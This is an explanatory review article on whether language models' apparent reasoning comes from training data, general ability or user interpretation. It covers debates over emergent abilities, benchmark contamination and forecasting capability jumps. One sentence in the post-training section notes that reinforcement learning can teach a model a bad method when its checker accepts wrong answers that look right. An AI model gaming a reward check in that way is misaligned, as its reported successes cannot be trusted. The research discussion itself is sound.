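# Training, Emergent Capability or User Interpretation: How to Tell Where a Language Model's Apparent Reasoning, Creativity and Ethical Judgement Come From

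## What the three explanations claim and what each predicts

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next piece, picking one and appending it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people use them to solve mathematical problems, write fiction and get moral advice. The replies often appear to show reasoning, creativity or ethical judgement, and researchers disagree about where that appearance comes from. The model may be reproducing material from its training. It may have a general ability that extends beyond the examples in that material. Or users may be supplying the apparent reasoning, creativity or judgement themselves, through what they type or how they interpret the reply.

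### From training data to reader

Developers start with pretraining. They run a very large body of text through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and adjust the weights bit by bit so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training, Verma (2026) imagines asking such a model for the capital of France. It may well produce more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because in its training text one quiz question usually follows another.

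Post-training covers everything developers do to the base model afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate worked examples of good responses. In preference tuning, people (or a smaller model that predicts people's preferences) compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model no examples to copy. The model writes several complete attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the steps that led to accepted answers more likely. The model can therefore learn a method that no demonstration contained, including a bad one if the program accepts wrong answers that look right.

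*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of one such pipeline, for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage added 100 billion more, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and a further stage added long documents. These three stages took about 47 days for the larger model, compared with about nine for post-training. The developers included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining text to prepare the model for later training. Reasoning found in a base model may therefore come from examples that developers added on purpose rather than from ordinary web pages.

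Commercial developers publish less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training on a proprietary mix of public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models, followed by post-training towards the values in a document called a constitution.

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. A reply then depends on the weights, the context and a random draw (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026, *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*). The context is all the text in front of the model, including the user's prompt, any standing instructions from the company running the service, and the conversation so far. The draw is random because the program samples among the likely next tokens. The same prompt can therefore yield a good answer one time and a poor one the next, so a single striking reply may not be typical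 of the model.

Most products also wrap the model in ordinary code that builds prompts, calls tools such as web search and processes the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. Much can depend on things outside the weights. For example, Anthropic's two models have identical weights but different safeguards, so if one refuses a biology question that the other answers, training cannot account for the difference.

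### Three meanings of "emergent"

People who credit a model with general ability often call the ability emergent. In the scaling literature, an emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller models lack. The term usually also implies that the ability appeared suddenly and unpredictably, though researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are.

Other writers use "emergent" to mean an ability that developers did not explicitly train for. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, found this definition ambiguous. It could mean that the model was trained on no data relevant to the ability, which one could establish only by showing that the training text held no basis for the output. Or it could mean that the developers did not know the relevant data was there, in which case training a model becomes, in Rogers and Luccioni's words, "a very expensive method to discover what data exists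 on the Web". Post-training has since narrowed the use of the term further, because a model rewarded for thousands of correct mathematical answers was explicitly trained in mathematics.

Complexity science uses "emergence" in an older and stricter sense, which Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) illustrate with fluids in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. Engineers can predict how water flows from its bulk properties, without following each molecule, because a coarser description captures what matters. The change need not be sudden. To show that a language model's ability is emergent in this sense, researchers would have to find a corresponding coarse structure inside the network, and a high test score is not enough. Krakauer and colleagues add that language models are "knowledge-in" systems, whose structure comes from a rich environment of human text, whereas the order in a crystal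 arises from simple parts obeying simple rules.

On a looser reading of the same idea, everything a network can do is emergent. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, takes this view in an explainer because designers specify only the network's basic structure and the training algorithm, and then discover what the trained network can do. That seems right, but it means we can't use the word "emergent" to distinguish a memorised answer from a general method, since both result from training.

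### Where the explanations actually differ

*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) defines generalisation as finding patterns in training data and using them to produce novel outputs. General ability is therefore a product of training, and attributing a model's behaviour to training doesn't rule it out. The more useful distinction is between stored content or a rehearsed style and a learned procedure that works on cases unlike those in training. For example, a model may have stored the fact that seven eights are fifty-six, or it may have learned to multiply. Testing it on two six-digit numbers that nobody has ever written down together can help show which. Style is easier to overlook. Imitation teaches the form of a good answer very well, so a model can write like a careful mathematician or a thoughtful adviser without the competence that usually goes with it.

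The claim that the user supplied the quality also covers two possibilities. The user may have changed the output by asking a leading question, correcting the model halfway through, or generating ten poems and showing friends the best. A stranger could see the improvement in the resulting text. Alternatively, the user may have read more into an output that nobody changed. This is the ELIZA effect, the tendency to find more understanding in a program's text than its workings justify.

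These explanations can all apply to the same conversation. Suppose a student asks a model for a proof. The model recalls a standard lemma and applies it correctly to a case that wasn't in its training data, but makes a mistake that the student points out. The student then admires one step as insightful, although it appears in any textbook. The model's memory, its general ability, the student's prompts and the student's interpretation all contributed to the apparent reasoning.

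Even a single network learns both rules and exceptions. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of English verbs, where a model can get "jumped" from "jump" by rule but has to memorise "went". *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds that pockets of memorisation coexist with broad generalisation, contrary to what theorists once expected.

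In a simple enough setting, one can measure how much a model has learned general rules and how much it has memorized. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses sequences from a grammar whose rules are known, so one can calculate how well perfect knowledge of those rules would compress them. A model that has learned nothing scores 0 bits, and one that has learned the grammar completely scores −14.51. If the score falls towards −14.51 on both training and held-out sequences, the model is learning the grammar. If training sequences score below −14.51, the model must have memorized particular sequences, because learning the grammar can't lower the score any further. Nobody can calculate such a limit for moral advice or short stories, because their true rules are unknown, and this causes most of the difficulty in the field.

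### Sorting behaviour by layer

*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes layer attribution, a general method for tracing behaviour to its source. It divides a system into a foundational computational layer, which consists of architecture, memory, attention and internal representations and determines what the system can do, and a behavioural modulation layer. The modulation layer shapes what the system does on a given occasion through its assigned role, its objectives, the people and programs it interacts with, and the rules of the institution that runs it. To find the source of a pattern, a researcher changes the prompt, the role, the measure of success or the constraints. A pattern that persists through these changes points to the foundational layer, while one that shifts points to modulation. Knowing the source helps in choosing a remedy. For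 example, if a medical system serves some groups of patients worse because it represents them poorly, rewriting its instructions may make its answers look better without correcting the fault.

This is a sensible first step, and it catches cases where the behaviour came from the prompt, but it can't always show where a behaviour comes from. A memorised proof and a general ability to prove things both sit in the foundational layer, and both can survive a change of role or tone. A change in behaviour is ambiguous too. Telling a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics, as CSET notes, even though those words contain no mathematics. The instruction brought out an ability the model already had, which researchers call elicitation.

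Post-training also fits the scheme awkwardly. Zhang and colleagues count training on human feedback mainly as modulation, but it changes the weights, and its effects persist in new conversations with different prompts. Neither layer covers what a reader adds by interpreting the output.

### Four tests

The three explanations are easier to tell apart when experiments intervene on the cause each one proposes. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is correct. A mixture of them would produce results somewhere in between.

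| What the experimenter does | Stored content or rehearsed style | General ability | People changed the output | People read more into the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alters the task so that the familiar answer no longer fits | Correctness drops while the manner of the answer stays the same | Correctness holds, if the new version is no harder | Correctness holds only if someone adapts the hints | A strict check finds little in either version; readers stay impressed |
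| Removes related training data and trains again | Performance drops | Performance holds, if the remaining text still teaches the method | Performance holds, if the model can still use the hints | Readers stay impressed as long as the text is fluent |
| Replays the task without the user's hints | Little change | Little change, unless the hints were bringing the ability out | Performance drops | Little change in the text or in the user's opinion of it |
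| Shows the text to raters who do not know its source | Ratings hold, unless raters recognise the original | Ratings hold | Ratings hold | Ratings fall below the user's own |

Altering the task takes the least effort of these and is the easiest to get wrong, because the new version may simply be harder. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) avoids this problem by counting illegal moves. As positions became less familiar, models working without added reasoning fell to the level of random play, which alone might mean only that unfamiliar positions are harder. But the rate of illegal moves also rose sharply, even though the rules are the same in every position. A player who had learned the rules in general form would not break them more often on an unfamiliar board.

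Removing training data requires knowing what the data was and paying to train the model again. The result is more informative if performance survives, because stored content is then a poor explanation. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, since the original model may have relied on memory or the retrained one may lack the examples it needed to learn a general method.

The replay without hints has a precedent in a test of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that a commission of experts had apparently verified the performance, but the horse failed when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they couldn't answer themselves. It had been picking up cues from the questioner's posture. Checking the taps could not have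 revealed this, because the answers were correct. The same paper mentions an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag.

Blind raters are not influenced by knowing that a machine wrote the text or by having taken part in the conversation. But like other readers, they tend to look for a mind behind fluent prose, so the test probably underestimates how much readers' interpretation contributes.

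Failures in every row need careful interpretation. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) collects advice from developmental and comparative psychology, whose subjects are often infants or animals that cannot explain themselves. This includes advice to distinguish competence from performance, since a model may have an ability but fail a test because of the format of a question. CSET makes the related point that tests can generally show that a capability is present but cannot show that it is absent.

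### How far a result should move anyone

Few of these tests settle a case outright, but Bayes' rule shows how much a result should count. The odds between two explanations after a result equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the result's probability under each explanation. Suppose someone alters a problem so that the published answer no longer works, and the model has a 0.8 chance of solving it if it has a general ability but a 0.2 chance if it relies on memory. A success then multiplies the odds in favour of general ability by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Anyone who began undecided should now put general ability at 80%. A sceptic who began with odds of 1 to 8 should move to 1 to 2, and can reasonably stay sceptical for now. A failure would divide the odds by 4.

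Now suppose the alteration was slight and both explanations predict a 0.9 chance that the model succeeds. The ratio is then 1, so even an elegant solution doesn't favor one explanation over the other.

Two independent successes of the stronger kind would give odds of 16 to 1. Ten rewordings of a single problem would not justify multiplying ten times, because a model that has memorised the trick will pass all of them. The calculation also compares only the explanations it includes. If the user coached the model through the altered problem, and coaching would also have produced a success with probability 0.8, the success does not change the odds between ability and coaching. Success on a new problem without coaching might have a probability of perhaps 0.8 if the model has the ability and 0.1 if its earlier success came from coaching, which would shift the odds towards ability by a factor of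 eight.

Schulz and Scheuber provide a real case where the ratio is near 1. Earlier researchers had given GPT-4, an OpenAI model, a twenty-item clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score was low at first, rose after it read about a car accident or a military ambush, and fell partway back when it read a relaxation exercise after the story. The researchers attributed the fall to the relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts, and all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. A model that only extrapolates from what people have written about trauma would therefore give much the same scores as a model in an anxiety-like state.

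So the experiment could not show whether GPT-4 had such a state. Two results did not match the forecasts. The earlier researchers had also reported a fall after a text meant to be neutral, a vacuum-cleaner manual, but that fall did not reappear when Schulz and Scheuber reran the experiment. In the new runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecaster had expected. Schulz and Scheuber treat this as a reason to examine the model's internal workings rather than as evidence of anxiety. They also audited 43 published studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out extrapolation from training text.

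## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that only larger models have. Size here means the number of weights or the amount of computation used in training, which usually grow together. As they grow, a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token on average, falls along a smooth curve. Developers can extend this curve to forecast the loss of a model they have not yet built. Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which test scores followed no such curve. On these tasks, several successively larger models did no better than guessing, and then an even larger one did much better.

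Arithmetic is the standard example. Researchers gave each model two solved problems in its prompt, followed by a new one to complete, such as a three-digit addition or a two-digit multiplication. Accuracy stayed close to zero until model size reached 13 billion weights for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. For three-digit addition alone, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports 1% accuracy for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

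Even experts found such jumps hard to foresee. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google later got above-chance results with a similar design by building a larger model, PaLM.

The sudden jumps in these graphs are weak evidence that the larger models had learned a method for the task. That inference rests on the doubtful assumptions that a store of memorised answers would grow steadily and that a method either works or doesn't.

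### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of weights N, as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability p that the model gets a given token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1. But an exact-match test gives credit only if every token is right. If the answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the probability of credit is p^L.

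For an answer of 30 tokens, the effect is large:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |

As the model improves, the last column, L(1 − p), falls steadily, while the middle column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the jump further. With p at 0.80, a model has about an 88% chance of getting all 100 questions wrong on a 100-question test, so it looks as if it can't do the task. On 10,000 questions it would get about a dozen right.

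Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not really independent, but the formula fits the general shape of the published curves. To test it, they took answers from four models in the GPT-3 family to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, and rescored them by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct. Under this scoring, the sharp rise became gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact matches.

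Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in a different way. The model gets a point only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. Its confidence in the right answer could therefore rise from 20% to 30% on many questions without improving its score, if another option still had a higher probability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that exact match and multiple-choice scoring accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

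Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already giving more probability to the correct answer while their scores remained near chance. However, they thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, partly because it did not account for the model sizes at which they occurred.

The smoother score isn't automatically better, either. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000 and useless to anyone who needs the sum. The 92% figure is also weaker evidence than it sounds. It shows which scores the claimed jumps appeared under, but Schaeffer and colleagues rescored only a few of the tasks to see whether the jump would disappear.

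Berti and colleagues also object to the cut-off that Schaeffer and colleagues used in their wider search for jumps. The measure divides the total range of scores by the typical change in score from one model size to the next, and only a result above 100 counts as a jump. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, far below the cut-off, although most people would say there was a jump between the last two.

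### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Performance on some tasks still jumps as models grow, even when the score gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues list modular arithmetic, facts about the periodic table, translation from French to English and conversion from phonetic script.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps during training as well as across model sizes. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks at regular intervals. On eight tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were two collections of exam questions (MMLU in English and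 C-Eval in Chinese) and two sets of mathematical word problems. At a loss of 2.2, the model gives the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 11%.

The threshold was about the same for all three sizes. A small model that had trained long enough to reach a given loss did about as well as a larger model that reached it sooner. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. On this account, size matters because increasing it is one way to lower the loss.

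They then rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures. The first, the probability that models gave to the correct option, showed the same turning point. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It started improving before the threshold because models became less confident in wrong answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75 without knowing anything, and no model did better than that before the threshold. The early improvement therefore supports Schaeffer and colleagues less than it seems to.

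*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that learned to recall sequences from earlier in their context. Models of different sizes mostly made their transitions at about the same loss, although the smallest made one at a slightly higher loss.

Loss is an imperfect guide. Its value depends on the training text and on how the developers split text into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 has no special meaning for another model family. Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models with almost identical loss behaved differently. Both were versions of Llama 2, an English-centred model from Meta, after further training in Basque. One was trained only on Basque text, while one-fifth of the other's text was English. The version with some English jumped by eight points on multiple-choice tests early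 in this training. The Basque-only version never made a similar jump, and it had lost most of its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

### Whether examples in the prompt explain the jump

In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, may account for many of the jumps. Most of the early tests put a few solved problems in the prompt, and larger models make better use of them. Lu and colleagues (2024) examined this explanation in "Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?"

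According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues tested how well models performed without examples in the prompt. They ran models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of them. One exception was a task about Hindu mythology, which a model can answer from memory. The other was a grammar test with made-up words, which requires knowledge of how language is built rather than reasoning about a problem. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge were enough to explain the apparent abilities, and that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, improves scores without producing real reasoning.

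If this is right, it removes one worry, that a model could acquire a reasoning skill nobody asked for and use it unprompted. But it does not show that the models were reciting. Someone who sees two solved problems in an unfamiliar format and then solves a third has generalised from the examples. The made-up tasks that Elhady and colleagues used are a clearer case. Their prompts contained no ordinary language, only examples such as lists of integers, each followed by its largest member, and the model had to infer the rule and apply it to a new list. A stored answer would be of little use there. The question is then how much of in-context learning consists of recognising a familiar task and how much consists of working out a new one.

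Lu and colleagues' result is also easy to overextend. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported "significant arithmetic abilities" in the largest model even without examples, though the model did better with them. Later models, after much more post-training, solve hard mathematical and scientific problems without examples. Berti and colleagues think this casts doubt on whether the findings still apply. They may be right, but removing the examples can't show whether post-training gave a model a new ability or taught it to use an old one without them.

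### Many training runs at each size

Nearly all of these graphs have another weakness, unrelated to the choice of score. Training is expensive, so each point usually represents a single model, trained once. Training it again from different random starting weights, or on the same text in a different order, might have produced a different result. A number called the seed fixes these random choices.

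In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the seed matters. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. The models wrote their answers from the last digit backwards, with markers to show which digits lined up. For a counting task, they used 250 seeds at each size, training on sequences of up to 30 numbers and testing on sequences of 60.

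At many sizes, some models could handle the longer problems and others failed almost completely, with few in between, although they all had the same design and training data. As size increased, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. But the share of successful models rose gradually, and their average score mostly did too.

A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose models that succeed at a task score 90%, those that fail score 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises in even steps from 13.5% to 81.5%. A researcher who trains only one model at each size doesn't see that average, and has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%. The researcher may well conclude that the ability needs a model of at least the size where the jump appeared, but someone who repeats the study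 with new seeds could find the jump at a different size. Zhao and colleagues found real cases of this, including the counting task, where one seed gave a sharp jump across the range of sizes and another gave an almost straight line.

Models had to reach a minimum size to succeed, but most succeeded only at much larger sizes. For addition, no model with fewer than three layers could handle the longer problems, while a few with three layers could. On the counting task, average performance fell as networks got wider, then rose. The average fell because fewer models succeeded, even though the successful ones kept improving.

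Zhao and colleagues checked whether strict scoring had created the two clusters. They replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the clusters remained. So the jumps in individual models were real, which contradicts the simplest reading of Schaeffer and colleagues. But the ability did not become available at a fixed model size, contrary to what many readers of Wei and colleagues had assumed.

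Training a full-sized language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored 25% or above. Beyond 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. The larger models already scored that high when MMLU made up 10% of the text.

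Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model was not producing valid answers. Most of the jump in this experiment therefore came from learning to answer with a letter, as the test required. The models that rose above 25% had also recovered some knowledge, but a reader who saw only the rising scores could easily mistake the change in format for a new understanding of law or physics.

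The grammar experiment reveals more about general ability. Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The question-making examples fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main one, which is correct English. The rules differ on a sentence like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the other gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?". Of the 80 six-layer models trained on text that favoured the correct rule, most got every such sentence right and some got every one wrong. The models that failed had also learned a rule they applied to new sentences, but it was the wrong one, and a test made of sentences like the training examples would not have revealed this.

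These experiments used small or partly reset models, and nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a frontier model to see whether the same thing happens. A study by Sun and Wang (2025), which Berti and colleagues summarise, covered thousands of publicly available models on 12 benchmarks, with more than one model per size. It found gradual and sometimes uneven changes, with no sharp jumps. This fits the idea that averaging over many models smooths out individual jumps, though the models also differed in design and training data.

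### Forecasting a jump

In 2026, researchers got better at predicting when a jump will come, at least in small models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. They followed ten training runs at each size, each with a different random seed. On a simple task that required repeating a sequence from earlier in the prompt, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten did at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models also succeeded sooner on average. Whenever a model succeeded, the probability it gave the correct token had stayed very low for much of training and then leapt from one saved copy of the model to the next.

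The leap coincided with a change in attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from just after the leap into the model from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the patterns are probably a cause of the leap rather than a side effect.

If an ability depends on an internal component that forms first, researchers can watch for that component to predict when the ability will appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this with 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds. The ability was induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. Induction relies on a component that attends to the previous token. The time at which this component formed predicted the order in which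 the models acquired induction almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the training run. A method based on the models' size and settings would have predicted the same time for all 30.

Howe also tried to make the forecast fail. In an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the component formed in ten models that could not acquire induction, and the simple rule gave a false alarm for every one. A stricter rule, which combined the component with other parts of the mechanism, gave no false alarms. This approach needs a specific ability with a known precursor. Nobody has identified a precursor for most of the abilities people want to know about in large models, such as the ability to help design a weapon.

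Developers of large models more often extrapolate from small ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes the DataDecide experiments, in which small models helped to choose between 25 bodies of training text. Continuous measures based on probability made results on five common benchmarks over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the computation the target model would need. Snell and colleagues (2024) give smaller models extra training on a task and measure how much earlier the jump comes. Berti and colleagues report that this method can forecast a jump in a model with up to four times the computation. Its results also suggest that some small models fail because their training text contained too few examples of the task, rather than because they are too small to learn it.

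Better forecasts weaken the claim that jumps in ability are unpredictable, which was part of the original idea of emergence. But they are weak evidence of what a model has learned, because one could also forecast when a model will have memorised the multiplication table.

### A stricter standard, and sudden memory

Krakauer and colleagues think the argument over curves has been about the wrong thing, because under their stricter definition an ability is emergent only if the network has formed a new structure with a shorter description. They compare a sudden jump in performance to a computer program that fails until a programmer adds the last loop and then works perfectly. The program improves suddenly because the programmer finished it, not because anything emerged. They also point out that a physicist studying freezing water can vary the temperature alone, whereas "scale" combines billions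 of weights with a vast amount of human text.

They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- adding more components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description
- a rapid change, like a phase transition, produces such an organisation
- the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them
- it finds a new set of basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities
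- abilities from one task help with different tasks

Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it, which would be a compact model of the game. A later study described the same contents as a large collection of rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues regard the case as unsettled, though no one disputes that the network predicts legal moves well.

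This standard comes much closer to capturing the difference between memory and general ability. A long list of stored answers has no short description, while a procedure for addition does. The standard is also much harder to apply, because researchers must look inside the network and show that the structure they find produces the behaviour. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues transplanted partly meet it for a very simple skill. Berti and colleagues, who adopt the standard, say that most of the 137 emergent abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against it.

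Memorisation can begin suddenly rather than grow steadily. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, they began to memorise them. There was a similar threshold in model size, and both thresholds appeared in a continuous measure of loss. Gu and colleagues explain this by a network's limited capacity, which training uses where it reduces the loss most. Below the threshold, that is always on the web text rather than the biographies.

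The effect of model size can also depend on the task. Wang and colleagues (2025), again as described by Berti and colleagues, compared the outputs of Pythia models with how often related phrases appeared together in the models' training text. Larger models' outputs followed those frequencies more closely on trivia questions, but less closely on mathematical word problems and translation.

So a sudden rise in a test score is very weak evidence of whether the model has begun to memorise or has found a general method, because it is about as likely in either case. A test on unfamiliar numbers would be better evidence, but three-digit additions are a poor choice for it. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a very large body of training text could contain many of the sums, a problem known as contamination.

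## Remembered answers and how they are detected

Training data can lead a model to a right answer in four ways. Suppose a model is asked how many rolls are left after a baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 100. It may have seen this exact text with its answer, 68, and recall it. It may have seen a near-duplicate, in which a florist puts 12 roses in each of 14 buckets and sells 100. It may have learned only a template from hundreds of problems that multiply two numbers and subtract a third, and so multiply and subtract even when a problem requires other operations. Or it may have learned a general ability to work out which quantities matter and how they combine, which, unlike the other three, also works on problems with a different structure.

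A model can also score well if it can predict the answers from surface features of the questions. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), using only such features as the words and word pairs in each question. On several benchmarks the classifiers predicted the right answers fairly well, although they had no capacity for the reasoning the tests were meant to measure. Some language models also did better on the questions the classifiers got right, but the pattern was uneven, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call it inconclusive.

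### Searching the training text

Anyone who has the training data can look for the test questions in it. Developers usually search for matching strings, such as 13 words in a row, and delete the documents that contain them. This search misses reworded questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material it can miss, including fragments of solutions, online discussions of a problem and synthetic text.

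Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched by meaning instead. They compared test questions with all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, both of which are public. To do this, they used a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. They then used a language model to classify whether the closest matches were "semantic duplicates", meaning that learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question.

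They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. No single standard filter they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic in Olmo's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

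One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the matching training text is an ordinary function that does so, the kind that anyone learning Python would see. Overlap like this means we can't tell from a good MBPP score whether the model is using memory or skill, but it doesn't show that the model has only memory.

To measure how much duplicates help, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose from 66% to between 85% and 88% on both halves, whether the copies were exact or rewritten. Training on texts that were only similar changed accuracy little. Olmo can't have improved on the half it wasn't trained on by recalling individual answers, so it had probably learned something closer to a template. Its score on a different detective-story test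 did not change, which is consistent with a template specific to MuSR. But that score was near chance throughout, so the test may have been too hard to show a modest improvement.

The result was different for programming, where training on rewritten duplicates of half the MBPP problems raised accuracy on the other half from 46% to 54%. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, HumanEval, rose from 55% to 67%. Training on near-duplicates can apparently teach a skill that carries over to another test.

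Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed duplicates into ordinary training examples at about the rate they had found in Olmo's data, four per test question in every 10,000 examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on MuSR questions they had not practised than the same models did after training without the duplicates. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse.

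### Unfinished questions and new ones

Researchers who can't see a model's training data have to look for signs of memory in its output. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of a test question and checked whether the models would supply the rest word for word. They studied Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1.

One question is, for how many whole numbers n greater than 1 is 2^24 a perfect nth power? Given the first 40% of the text, which ends before 2^24 appears, a Qwen model wrote the rest exactly and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama made up a different question, about divisors. The table shows how often each model completed a question exactly after seeing 60% of it.

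| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench, the figures were 2% and 1%. A model can't work out the answers to half of MATH-500 without the full questions, so Qwen's score is strong evidence that its training data contained the benchmark.

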